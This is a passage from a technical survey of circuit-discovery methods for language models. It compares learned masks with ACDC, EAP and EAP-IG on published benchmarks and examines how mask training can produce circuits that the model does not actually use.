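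Some independent evidence supports $Q$. The known circuits in InterpBench score between 97% and 100%, the published IOI circuit scores 99%, and scores generally fall as more of a circuit's parts are swapped for others. For IOI, the average drops to 48% when three-quarters of the edges are different. But the published docstring circuit scores only 34%, so either that circuit is poor or $Q$ is a poor test of it.

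The restoration experiment shows that the surrounding signals can determine which circuit scores better, but it is weaker evidence that restoring them reveals the better circuit. With 50 attempts per pair, the same search might also reverse many correct rankings. And when it restores 80% of the groups, both circuits are close to the full model, so a very small difference can determine their order. Geng and colleagues accept that restored signals may supply information the circuit couldn't compute by itself. They also accept that they have shown a failure to rank behaviour, not a failure to identify the mechanism.

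Their results are still a good reason not to choose between masks of equal size based on a small difference in KL divergence. A researcher can also measure agreement on held-out prompts, then repeat both measurements with a second ablation. If the masks' ranking changes, the scores don't establish which mask is better.

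## How learned masks compare with other search methods

Learned masks did slightly worse than greedy search in the first direct comparison, in 2023, and much better in a second one in 2024, which used a different kind of mask and a different measure of performance. The ranking is less clear in later benchmarks, mainly because gradient-based scoring methods have improved.

### Node masks against ACDC

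Conmy and colleagues measured how well each method recovered the edges of circuits that people had found by hand. Each method has a setting that controls the size of its circuit, such as ACDC's threshold or the penalty weight in subnetwork probing. They varied this setting and plotted the share of the hand-found edges that the method recovered against the share of other edges it wrongly included. The area under the resulting curve is 1 for a perfect ranking of the edges and about 0.5 for guessing.

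The table gives these areas for ACDC, subnetwork probing (with one mask per node) and a gradient score for whole components. All three methods used interchange ablation, first with the KL divergence as the objective and then with each task's own score.

| Task | ACDC, KL | Node mask, KL | Gradient, KL | ACDC, task score | Node mask, task score | Gradient, task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
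| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |

ACDC's advantage over the mask depends on the objective. With the KL divergence, ACDC's area is about 0.05 higher on every task. With the task scores, the mask beats ACDC on two of the three tasks, and ACDC does worse than guessing on Greater-Than. Conmy and colleagues consider the KL divergence the least flawed objective they tried, so the left half of the table is the better guide. The ablation affected the mask's results even more than the objective did. When the researchers replaced removed parts with zeros and kept the KL objective, the mask's areas fell to between 0.16 and 0.49, while ACDC's were between 0.54 and 0.91.

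The coarseness of node masks is at most part of the explanation for ACDC's lead. A node mask can't drop an edge between two nodes that it keeps, which seems to put it at an unfair disadvantage when methods are scored on edges. But ACDC also led when Conmy and colleagues scored the methods on nodes alone, by 0.02 on docstring, 0.06 on Greater-Than and 0.04 on IOI. The published circuits are also an unreliable standard. Conmy and colleagues warn that the people who found them probably included unnecessary edges and missed more important ones.

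### Edge masks on GPT-2 small

Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and EAP on their 30-template IOI dataset and judged the circuits mainly by their KL divergence from the model on held-out prompts. All three methods ran on one H100 GPU and removed about 96.6% of GPT-2 small's edges, leaving about 1,100.

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 400 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
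|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | 0.88 | 40,759 s | Not run | Not run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.66 | 43 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.22 | 2,931 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

With 200 examples, Edge Pruning took 46 minutes and ACDC took more than five hours. ACDC's circuit was also much less faithful, with a KL divergence of 0.92, which is worse than the 0.69 for an even guess between the two names. EAP took only 21 seconds, but its circuit typically gave the model's predicted tokens about a thirtieth of the probability that the model did.

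With 100,000 examples, the order of the run times changes, and Edge Pruning becomes four times as fast as EAP. This is because Edge Pruning takes the same number of steps regardless of dataset size, while the run times of EAP and ACDC grow with the dataset. At its rate on the smaller datasets, ACDC would need almost four months for 100,000 examples.

The reversal between EAP and Edge Pruning matters less because EAP's circuits didn't improve with more data, so a researcher using EAP can stop after 200 examples, which take 21 seconds. Judging by the times, EAP took about 0.12 seconds per example and Edge Pruning about 0.03, even though Edge Pruning needs at least as much computation per example. The difference probably comes from batch sizes or the code.

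Edge Pruning's advantage was largest at high sparsity. On the same IOI dataset, its circuit with about 390 edges (98.8% removed) matched ACDC's circuit with about 1,040 edges (96.8% removed), both in KL divergence and in the gap between the two names' scores. On Greater-Than, Edge Pruning was clearly more faithful than both other methods. But on IOI with a single template, and on the task of choosing "he" or "she", the three methods were close at low sparsity, and Edge Pruning was only slightly ahead at high sparsity. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that testing edges one at a time, or with a linear estimate, is good enough for tasks this simple.

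Edge Pruning's advantage may come partly from the metric, KL divergence, which it minimises directly. ACDC uses KL divergence only to accept or reject single removals, and EAP can't use it at all. Edge Pruning's circuits also had the best task performance on all four tasks, which is some evidence that its advantage isn't limited to the metric it optimises. Edge Pruning and ACDC were about equal on an older measure, agreement with circuits found by hand. When Bhaskar and colleagues compared the nodes in each circuit with those in the published circuits, Edge Pruning did slightly better on IOI and slightly worse on Greater-Than.

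The experiments don't show how much of the improvement since 2023 comes from edge-level masks. Bhaskar and colleagues left subnetwork probing out of their comparison because it had already performed worse than ACDC. Edge Pruning also differs from subnetwork probing in other ways, such as raising its target sparsity during training.

### Two programs with known circuits

Nobody knows the correct circuit in a trained language model with certainty, but researchers know it for a Tracr model because the compiler computes the weights directly from a program, without training. The program is written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLPs can do.

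Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning on two such transformers. One has two layers and outputs, at each position, the share of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the input "a, x, b, x", the right output is 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5. The other has three layers and reverses a list. Edge Pruning recovered both circuits with no missing or extra edges.

This rules out some gross failures, but it doesn't show that learned masks are better than other methods. Edge Pruning used zero ablation for this test, and Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC also recovers both circuits exactly with zero ablation, at any threshold above zero. The unnecessary edges in these transformers must therefore have practically no effect on the output. In a trained network, many edges have small effects, and a search method has to distinguish the ones that matter from the ones that don't. When Conmy and colleagues switched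 to interchange ablation, ACDC's areas under the curve fell to 0.68 on the first program and 0.20 on the second.

Edge Pruning recovered the list-reversing circuit only after Bhaskar and colleagues changed the training schedule, and it is much easier to tell that a schedule needs changing when the correct circuit is known. Results from two tiny programs can't show how often the method would find an unknown circuit with fixed settings.

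### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), fixes the tasks, prompts, corrupted prompts and scoring so that new methods can all be judged in the same way. Its circuit tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, though some do too poorly on certain tasks to be worth testing on them.

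MIB scores a method over a range of circuit sizes instead of judging a single circuit. For a circuit $\mathcal C$, let $m(\mathcal C)$ be the average gap in raw scores between the right answer and a wrong one, usually the answer to the corrupted prompt. The faithfulness of the circuit is

$$f(\mathcal C) = \frac{m(\mathcal C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal G) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\mathcal G$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. The value is 0 if the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model and 1 if it reproduces the model's gap. Mueller and colleagues compute $f$ for circuits that keep 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges, plot it against the share $k$ of edges kept, and summarise the curve in two ways:

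$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(\mathcal C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(\mathcal C_k)\big|\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task better, and it can exceed 1 if they produce a larger gap between the right and wrong answers than the model does. The circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuits' behavior is from the model's, so lower is better. A method whose circuits matched the model's gap at every circuit size would get a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0.

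Uniform gradient sampling (UGS), the method of Li and Janson, is the only learned mask among the original baselines. The table compares it with the main alternatives on the model–task pairs where it ran. One version of EAP-IG interpolates between the clean and corrupted prompts at the embeddings, and the network computes everything after that. The other interpolates inside each layer separately, which takes many more runs. Exact patching measures each edge's effect by ablating that edge alone. The second column is a separate test on a small transformer that Mueller and colleagues trained to follow a known circuit for IOI. It gives the area under the curve for finding that circuit's edges, so higher is better in that column.

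| Method | Known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 on IOI | CMD, Qwen on IOI | CMD, Qwen on multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, at the embeddings | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, inside each layer | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| UGS | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

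UGS is close to the best methods on IOI. On the known circuit, it ranks fourth of ten methods, behind the layer-by-layer version of EAP-IG and two versions of EAP with constant replacement values. Its CPR was 0.97 and 0.98 on the two IOI tests, compared with 1.85 and 1.63 for EAP-IG at the embeddings. These lower scores are not a defect, because UGS trains its mask to imitate the model, and a perfect imitation scores 1. On the multiple-choice task, UGS is clearly behind EAP and EAP-IG, though its CPR of 1.17 was the highest of all the baselines, just ahead of EAP-IG's 1.16.

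These results raise doubts about the main argument for learned masks, which is that a search should adjust edges together because they interact. Mueller and colleagues point out that UGS considers many edges at once but does not perform best. Exact patching, which considers each edge alone, does very badly on Qwen, though this may be partly because the researchers could run it on only a few examples. EAP-IG does well even though it also scores edges without learning which others will be removed. Averaging the gradient along the path to the corrupted prompt seems to correct much of the error in EAP, which takes the gradient at a single point.

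But MIB's scoring method hides the differences that Bhaskar and colleagues found. The integral weights every percentage of edges equally, so circuits with more than half the edges count for half of the score, and circuits with less than 5% count for a twentieth. If a method's circuits failed completely with 2% of the edges or fewer and matched the model perfectly with 5% or more, its CMD would be about 0.03, the same as four of the methods in the table get for GPT-2 on IOI. In GPT-2 small, 2% of the edges is 650 edges, and people who want to understand a circuit would usually prefer a smaller one. The scores also depend only on the gap between two answers, so they don't measure the shifts in the rest of the distribution that gave EAP such a high KL divergence.

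The set-up probably also disadvantages UGS. Mueller and colleagues chose one penalty weight and ranked the edges by their final probabilities to build circuits of every size. Li and Janson's training pushes nearly all of these probabilities close to 0 or 1. The ranking then separates kept edges from removed ones, but is a much weaker guide to which kept edges belong in a smaller circuit. Training a new mask for each size would be fairer but take more compute. The multiple-choice task also has only 110 training prompts, which may be too few to fit that many masks.

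Memory is a clearer limitation of learned masks. UGS didn't fit on an 80 GB GPU for Gemma-2 2B or Llama-3.1 8B, even with one prompt at a time, so it has no scores for those models. EAP and EAP-IG ran on all four models. An edge mask has been trained on a larger model, CodeLlama-13B, but that took 32 GPUs.

### The 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP workshop used the same benchmark for an open competition, in which three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes and compares these methods.

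Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods in three ways. They averaged the scores from EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG, which can be done without training. They also used EAP-IG scores as the starting mask logits for Edge Pruning, so that training begins from a rough answer. Finally, they averaged the three gradient scores with the result of that Edge Pruning run.

Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores but selected edges differently. Because an edge can have a positive score on some prompts and a negative one on others, they recomputed the scores on many random resamples of the training prompts and dropped the edges whose sign was unstable. They then reserved a share of the circuit for edges that help with the task and filled the rest with the edges with the largest effects in either direction. They also used an optimiser to build the circuit as a whole instead of adding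 edges greedily.

| Method | GPT-2 on IOI, CPR / CMD | Qwen on IOI, CPR / CMD | Qwen on multiple choice, CPR / CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, at the embeddings | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 |
| EAP-IG with better edge selection | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.71 / 0.01 | 1.04 / 0.08 |
| Average of three gradient scores | 2.11 / 0.02 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 0.79 / 0.07 |
| Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG | 2.37 / 0.03 | 1.71 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.07 |
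| Average of all four | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |

Adding the learned mask to the average raises the CPR on two of the three tests, most of all on multiple choice, where the gradient scores alone do poorly. Measured by CMD, though, methods without any training do about as well on IOI. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner and that which method does best depends on the score used to compare them.

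Edge Pruning's CPR of 2.37 is surprising because the method normally imitates the model, which should give a value near 1. Arad and colleagues may have trained it with a different loss, but they don't describe one. They also don't report results for Edge Pruning from its usual starting point, so it is unclear how much the EAP-IG scores helped.

Small differences in the table also mean little because the baseline rows repeat the numbers that Mueller and colleagues reported for the public test set, although the captions give the results as scores on the private one. On the private set, EAP-IG's CPR for GPT-2 on IOI was 1.89, the same value as in the row for better edge selection. Arad and colleagues didn't compare run times, so the table can't show whether a slightly better score was worth a training run.

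### Learned masks over latents

An online post, *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, compares learned masks with gradient-based attribution scores on sparse-autoencoder latents instead of edges. It claims that the masks beat attribution scores cut off at a threshold. This is plausible, because joint training can account for latents that substitute for one another. The masks also act on nodes, so they avoid the extra storage that edge masks need, which helps with a model of that size. But the comparison covers only one kind of unit in one model, and the circuit results in MIB and the shared task can't confirm it.

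A learned mask can be a good way to choose among latents even where masking a vector's ordinary dimensions would work better. In MIB's second set of experiments, Mueller and colleagues trained binary masks to find the part of an internal vector that stores a particular piece of information, such as the answer to a question. They then replaced that part with its value from another prompt and checked whether the output changed as predicted. For Gemma-2 2B on the easier science questions, it did so 82% of the time, averaged over layers, when the mask covered the vector's ordinary dimensions, and 70% of the time when it covered latents.

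### A search that trains on pass or fail

All the masks described so far are trained using the gradient of a loss. In *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026) use only a yes-or-no test. They train a policy, a separate model that proposes sets of parts, and a verifier accepts a set if it is sufficient for the task. They aim to find every minimal set, meaning every sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any part were removed.

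The policy proposes a batch of sets at a time. Tsui and colleagues assume that adding parts to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, so accepting {a, b} implies that {a, b, c} and every other set containing both a and b are sufficient too. Each proposal gets credit for the sets that it alone shows to be sufficient. If a batch contains {a, b} and {a, b, c}, the larger set gets no credit. If it contains {a, b} and {c, d}, both get credit, because neither contains the other. A plain size penalty would instead push the policy towards the single smallest set.

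Tsui and colleagues searched the 476 heads and MLPs of Qwen3-1.7B for circuits on ten subjects from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The verifier runs a circuit with interchange ablation and accepts it if its KL divergence from the full model is less than a fifth of the divergence when every part is replaced. One baseline was a hard concrete mask trained separately for each subject. ACDC determined its own circuit size, while all the other methods had to keep the same number of parts.

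Only ACDC and the new method found circuits that passed on the prompts used for the search; the hard concrete mask and EAP did not. ACDC returned one circuit per subject, while the new method returned several for some subjects. For three of them, it returned 14, 10 and 8 circuits, with median sizes between 49 and 67 parts. On held-out questions, the new method's circuits kept substantially more of the model's behaviour than masks made by ranking parts.

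The hard concrete mask did fail here, but the result is limited in scope. The two successful methods check each step against the actual output of a circuit whose parts are fully on or off. A hard concrete mask is trained with many parts partly on, and cutting it to a preset size can remove parts the circuit relied on. The experiment also masked whole components, so it doesn't show how well Edge Pruning or UGS would have done with edges.

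The new search may also be hard to extend to edges. It gets only one bit per proposal to work out which parts matter, whereas one backward pass gives a slope for every mask. Li and Janson found that estimates based only on losses were too noisy for a graph with thousands of edges, a much larger problem than one with 476 parts. The assumption that extra parts never do harm is also false for some circuits, as Tsui and colleagues acknowledge, so they require only local minimality, which tests the removal of single parts.

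### Choosing a method

EAP-IG is the sensible choice for a first look at almost any model. It needs only a few times as much computation as EAP, which takes seconds on GPT-2 small, and it has no training settings to tune. It is also safer when only about a hundred prompts are available, because UGS did poorly with that few.

Edge Pruning is worth the extra time if the circuit has to be small and reproduce the model's whole output distribution. On a model the size of GPT-2 small, it takes less than an hour on one GPU. It is most worthwhile for tasks with varied wording and for datasets with thousands of examples, since a larger dataset hardly changes the run time. Starting from EAP-IG scores is a reasonable default, though nobody has shown how much it helps.

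For models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the choice of method usually depends on available memory. With one GPU, the practical options are EAP-IG or a mask on nodes, such as the multi-granular method that Haider and colleagues ran on Llama 3.1-8B. Edge masks need several GPUs, and no published head-to-head result shows that they beat EAP-IG at this scale.

ACDC is now hard to recommend for finding edges in anything larger than a toy model. With only a few hundred components, though, greedy removal is computationally feasible, and it passed a test on Qwen3-1.7B that a learned mask failed. At that scale, researchers can run both methods and keep whichever circuit does better on held-out prompts.

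## When training builds a circuit the model does not use

A circuit that does well on held-out prompts can do the task, but the intact model may do it differently or not at all. A mask with $n$ switches defines $2^n$ possible networks, and training searches for the one with the lowest loss. When $n$ is large, some of these networks will do things that the intact model never does.

Suppose one node raises the score of "she" over "he" by 3 after a female name and lowers it by 3 after a male name, while a second node does the opposite. Their effects cancel, so the model gives both pronouns the same probability. If a mask deletes the second node, the remaining network gives the right pronoun a probability of 0.95. The deletion alone created this behaviour, since the weights did not change. The worry about learned masks is that choosing what to delete adds information about the task, and a circuit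 may perform well because of this information instead of what the model does.

### Deletion as a form of training

Cao and colleagues reasoned that a mask can't learn much by itself because it can only remove weights. Two 2019 studies of image classifiers show how much it can learn when every weight has its own switch. In both, the weights keep their random initial values, so there is no existing ability for the mask to find.

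*Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) builds on a pruning experiment by Frankle and Carbin, who trained a network, set its smallest weights to zero, returned the others to their initial random values and trained again. Zhou and colleagues skipped the retraining. Applying the mask to the initial weights raised accuracy on handwritten digits from about 10% (chance) to nearly 40%. Keeping the weights that had ended up large without changing sign raised it to 79%. They then trained masks directly by gradient descent. The table gives test accuracies in per cent.

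| Network | Mask from the better rule | Trained mask | Trained mask, weights rescaled | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 79.3 | 95.3 | 97.8 | 97.7 |
| 2 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 22.3 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| 4 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 23.7 | 65.4 | 71.7 | 75.4 |
| 6 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 24.0 | 65.3 | 76.3 | 78.3 |

On MNIST, the rescaled mask did as well as ordinary training, and on CIFAR-10 it came within two points of ordinary training in the deepest network. Rescaling multiplies a layer's weights by the total number of weights divided by the number kept, so a layer that keeps a quarter of its weights has them multiplied by four. This improved the deepest network's result by 11 points. Each mask result is the best from several tries with different shares of weights removed, which makes the masks look slightly better than they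 are.

Zhou and colleagues sum up their explanation as "masking is training". Their masks mostly removed weights that ordinary training had been moving towards zero, so setting them to zero moved them further in the same direction.

The link is even clearer in the method of Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*. They give each weight $w$ a score $s$ and keep only the highest-scoring share of weights in each layer. With learning rate $\alpha$, the score changes at each step by

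$$\Delta s \;=\; -\alpha\, w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \;=\; w\,\Delta w,$$

where $\Delta w = -\alpha\,\partial L/\partial w$ is the change that ordinary gradient descent would make to the weight. A score therefore rises when ordinary training would push the weight away from zero, and falls when it would push the weight towards zero. Mask training follows the same gradients as weight training, but its only way to act on them is to keep or delete.

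Ramanujan and colleagues found a subnetwork inside a large image classifier with random weights (a Wide ResNet-50) that matched the performance of a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The subnetwork was smaller than the ResNet-34. They left every weight at its random value, including those of the first and last layers.

### From random weights to trained models

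Ramanujan and colleagues attribute their result to the number of subnetworks. If each subnetwork has a tiny probability $q$ of working, the probability that none of $S$ subnetworks works is roughly $(1-q)^S$, which approaches zero as $S$ grows. This treats the subnetworks as independent, although they share weights. The fully connected network in the table has about 266,000 weights, so it has $2^{266{,}000}$ subnetworks, a number with about 80,000 digits.

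A mask on the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small can select far fewer subnetworks, $2^{156}$ in total, and it can't change anything inside a component. A mask this coarse would be very unlikely to find a circuit for indirect object identification in a GPT-2 with random weights. Masks on edges, neurons or single weights have many more options, so the results on random networks are a more serious concern for them.

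But a trained model is a much better starting point than a random model, because it already contains nodes that detect names, genders or question words. A mask may only have to change where their signals go. So a mask too coarse to build a behaviour from random weights might still build a new one from trained weights.

In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) trained small networks to receive two digits and report one or the other, depending on whether both are odd or both are even. They then used the method of Ramanujan and colleagues to train masks that keep 5% of the weights and always report the same one of the two digits. The masks did substantially better on trained networks than on random ones, which shows that they used something the networks had learned. But the networks never did this task without the masks. Training the same kind of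 mask on a copy of the model with random weights is therefore a useful control, but it can't detect when a mask uses trained parts for a task the model doesn't do.

### Circuits small enough to read in full

The question matters for the weight-sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in November 2025, because their circuits are meant to be complete explanations. These circuits are about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models. After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had few connections.

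The circuit for closing a Python string has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. The first MLP produces two signals, one that is positive for any opening quotation mark and one that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string, where the model predicts the closing mark.

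Gao and colleagues tested their circuits in two ways. When they fixed every node outside a circuit at its mean value, the circuit still did the task (sufficiency). When they ablated only the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the model running, performance fell severely (necessity). The second result rules out circuits made entirely of parts the model doesn't use, but a part could still be necessary to both the model and the circuit while doing different things in each.

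Better evidence comes from a circuit that decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One head averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. If the model works this way, it should make mistakes on long nested lists, which dilute the average, and after an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment, which raises it. The intact model made both kinds of mistake, and ordinary models of similar ability also made the first. If training the mask had built a mechanism the model does not use, the circuit would be unlikely to predict such specific mistakes.

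Gao and colleagues interpreted circuits for only three of their 20 tasks, though. They chose these tasks because the circuits looked simple, and they spent about a day on each. They also removed some redundant parts of the bracket circuit by hand and rescaled two nodes to compensate.

They acknowledge that fixing nodes at their means is an imperfect test of faithfulness. A stricter test would replace each removed node with a value it takes on other text, and in early experiments their circuits did much worse on this test. They still defend mean ablation, arguing that unusual combinations of signals should harm performance much more often than help it. This is probably true of randomly chosen deletions, but a search compares a huge number of sets and keeps one that performs well, so even rare helpful combinations can end up in the result.

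### A circuit for a nonsense task

In February 2026, Jacob Drori published a replication of this work using small transformers trained on simple stories. The main result replicated on two of three tasks, where sparse models had smaller circuits than an ordinary model at the same loss. On the third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable. Drori then checked whether they matched what the models were doing.

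One test used a nonsense task that a model would not learn from stories. It was adapted from a task of completing a sentence such as "when Rita went home," with "she" or "he", using ten common names. In the nonsense version, the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Training found a mask with about 30 nodes that did this with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to an average probability of about 0.95 for the correct word. The original task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

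So a small circuit with a low loss is not enough to show that the model does the task. Drori finds the difference in size somewhat reassuring. As a control, a researcher could train masks on several nonsense versions of a task and see how much smaller the circuit for the real task is. The nonsense task may also be easier than it looks, because the model already separates male from female names and the mask only has to make this signal favour two other words.

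In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) found the same problem in a vision transformer, which applies the transformer architecture to images. Zhang trained masks over 74,160 nodes to find the part of the model that recognises a single class. As a control, Zhang trained masks to make the model give one class's answer to images of an unrelated class. These masks kept 19% of the nodes, and the masked model gave the assigned answer for 92.9% of new images. With random labels, accuracy on new images was 52.5%, close to chance, as expected when the labels contain no rule that could apply to new images. This result confirms that the test was sound, but it doesn't show a limit on what masks can memorise.

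To address this, Zhang trains on the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels. When Zhang used labels on a heavily pruned version of the vision transformer, the circuits separated their class from the others with 90.4% accuracy, compared with the model's 82.6%. Edge Pruning and DiscoGP already use the model's output as their target, so their training would not favor a circuit that learns a nonsense task. But a circuit can still reproduce the model's answers by a method the model does not use.

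### Parts that change their role

Drori found several examples of such differences in circuits for real tasks. In the pronoun circuit, the one remaining attention head attended equally to every word, because the mask had removed all the parts that determine where it attends. In the intact model, the same head attends strongly to the name. The circuit still worked because the signals the head copied were strong on names and close to zero on other words, so averaging over the sentence mostly gave the signal from the name. Anyone reading this circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to attend selectively to the name.

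Some nodes also responded to different things in the circuit and in the model:

- One node in a pronoun task was negative on female names in the circuit but positive on male names in the model.
- Another tracked the gender of the first name in the circuit, but its value at the end of the sentence didn't depend on that name in the model.
- In the question task, a node separated questions from statements in the circuit but not in the model.

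In the first change, the deletions may only have shifted the node's values on names, since it gives male names higher values than female names in both cases. The other two changes are more serious because the explanation drawn from the circuit is wrong for the model. Drori shows three examples and doesn't estimate how common such changes are.

Drori also ranked nodes by how much removing them damaged the intact model, then counted how many of the top 20 or so were in the circuit. All the circuits Drori checked did poorly. However, the missing nodes often had no recognisable meaning, and Drori suspects they mostly keep the network's signals in their normal range. In that case, a circuit could omit them and still describe the task-specific steps correctly.

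### A rule that fails on other prompts

The clearest evidence comes from a simplified version of the indirect object task. The sentences contain two names and end with a pronoun for the first, as in "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". Drori trained masks only on sentences with one male and one female name. Two rules fit these sentences perfectly: match the gender of the first name, or choose the opposite gender to the second name. When both names have the same gender, the rules disagree and only the first gives the right answer.

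The larger model Drori tested on this task gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.89 on mixed-gender sentences and 0.81 on same-gender ones, so it must have relied mainly on the first rule. Drori trained 100 masks on this model with different random starting points and data orders, and 77 of them met the target loss. Many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender sentences because they had learned the second rule.

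This happened partly because both rules fit the training data. Adding same-gender sentences would probably fix this case, but only because Drori knew the alternative rule. For most tasks, researchers don't have a list of every rule that fits their prompts. The second rule may also have a weak influence in the model, which would help explain why 0.81 is lower than 0.89. The masks would then have found a real but minor part of the model that looked like the whole mechanism.

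All 100 runs used the same settings, chosen by an automatic tuner, so they are not 100 independent tests. Drori used three simple tasks on newly trained models and removed parts by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with their mean values. The replication therefore doesn't show that the string or bracket circuit is wrong. Drori concludes that the method of finding circuits is flawed and leaves open whether weight-sparse training makes models easier to understand.

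### Normalisation can amplify a weak signal

So few nodes can be enough partly because layer normalisation rescales a vector to a standard length before it reaches the next part of the network. Suppose the standard length is 10. In the intact model, ten nodes each add 1 to the direction that favours "she", and other signals bring the vector's length to 50. Normalisation multiplies everything by 10/50, so "she" gets a lead of 2 over "he". A circuit keeps only one of the ten nodes and removes most of the other signals, so the length falls to 4. Normalisation then multiplies everything by 10/4, and the one remaining node gives "she" a lead of 2.5.

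| | Signal for "she" | Length of the vector | Lead after rescaling | Probability of "she" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 10 | 50 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| One node kept | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| One node kept, scale frozen | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The circuit has a tenth of the model's signal but a lower loss, because normalisation multiplies by 10/4 instead of 10/50. In the last row, the circuit has to use the intact model's scale, and it would need all ten nodes to get below 0.15, the loss limit that Gao and colleagues usually set.

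This kind of rescaling helped even in random networks, where Zhou and colleagues got higher accuracy from a mask when they scaled up the surviving weights. Normalisation in a transformer does something similar automatically. Drori found that the final vector was smaller in pruned models than in intact ones, so normalisation amplified it more.

One remedy is to freeze the scale. For each batch of prompts, Drori ran the intact model, saved the numbers that normalisation divided by, and used them in the circuit. This produced much larger circuits at the same loss, as expected from the example. On same-gender sentences, circuits found with frozen scales chose the right pronoun more often in the larger model but less often in the smaller one. Drori found the result for the smaller model surprising and suggests that the automatically chosen settings may have happened to work poorly for it.

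To measure how much circuits rely on the extra amplification, Zhang took circuits trained with ordinary normalisation on labels and froze the normalisation scale. Accuracy fell by 22.6 points in the original vision transformer and by 11.3 points in a version with 90% of its weights removed. Because this reliance differs between models, normalisation can bias a comparison of their circuit sizes.

Training with an exactly frozen scale caused a new problem. Fixing the removed nodes at their means can make a vector much larger than it is in the intact model, and dividing by the old, smaller scale then produces numbers too large for the computer to handle. In Zhang's experiments, nine circuits lost all their nodes. Zhang therefore divides by

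$$\max(s_{\text{clean}},\, s),$$

where $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the intact model's scale on the same image and $s$ is the circuit's own. If the circuit's vector is smaller than the model's, this has the same effect as freezing, so normalisation can't amplify it more than the model would. If the vector is larger, normalisation shrinks it as usual.

Even freezing normalisation doesn't remove every form of amplification. After choosing a circuit, Gao and colleagues fit a scale and a shift to its final scores, because the circuits are often badly calibrated. They say it is unclear whether this correction is justified in general. Multiplying the scores by ten would turn the lead of 0.2 in the table back into 2. A researcher who freezes normalisation should therefore also report the loss before any such correction.

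### Deletions whose errors cancel

A mask may also delete nodes that matter, as long as the resulting errors cancel out. A researcher who works on parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into simpler components, suggested this in a comment on Drori's results.

For example, suppose the right answer has a lead of 3 in the intact model. The circuit's nodes alone supply this lead, and four nodes outside the circuit contribute $-4$, $3$, $2$ and $-1$, which add up to zero. The table shows the effect of removing different groups of these four, assuming there are only two possible answers.

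| Outside nodes removed | Lead of the right answer | Its probability | KL from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.95 | 0 |
| All four | 3 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Each with probability one half | $-2$ to 8 | 0.12 to over 0.99 | 0.27 on average |
| Those contributing 3 and 2 | $-2$ | 0.12 | 1.84 |

The usual test removes all four at once and gives the circuit a perfect score, although each affects the model's output. Freezing normalisation wouldn't help, because the example involves no rescaling.

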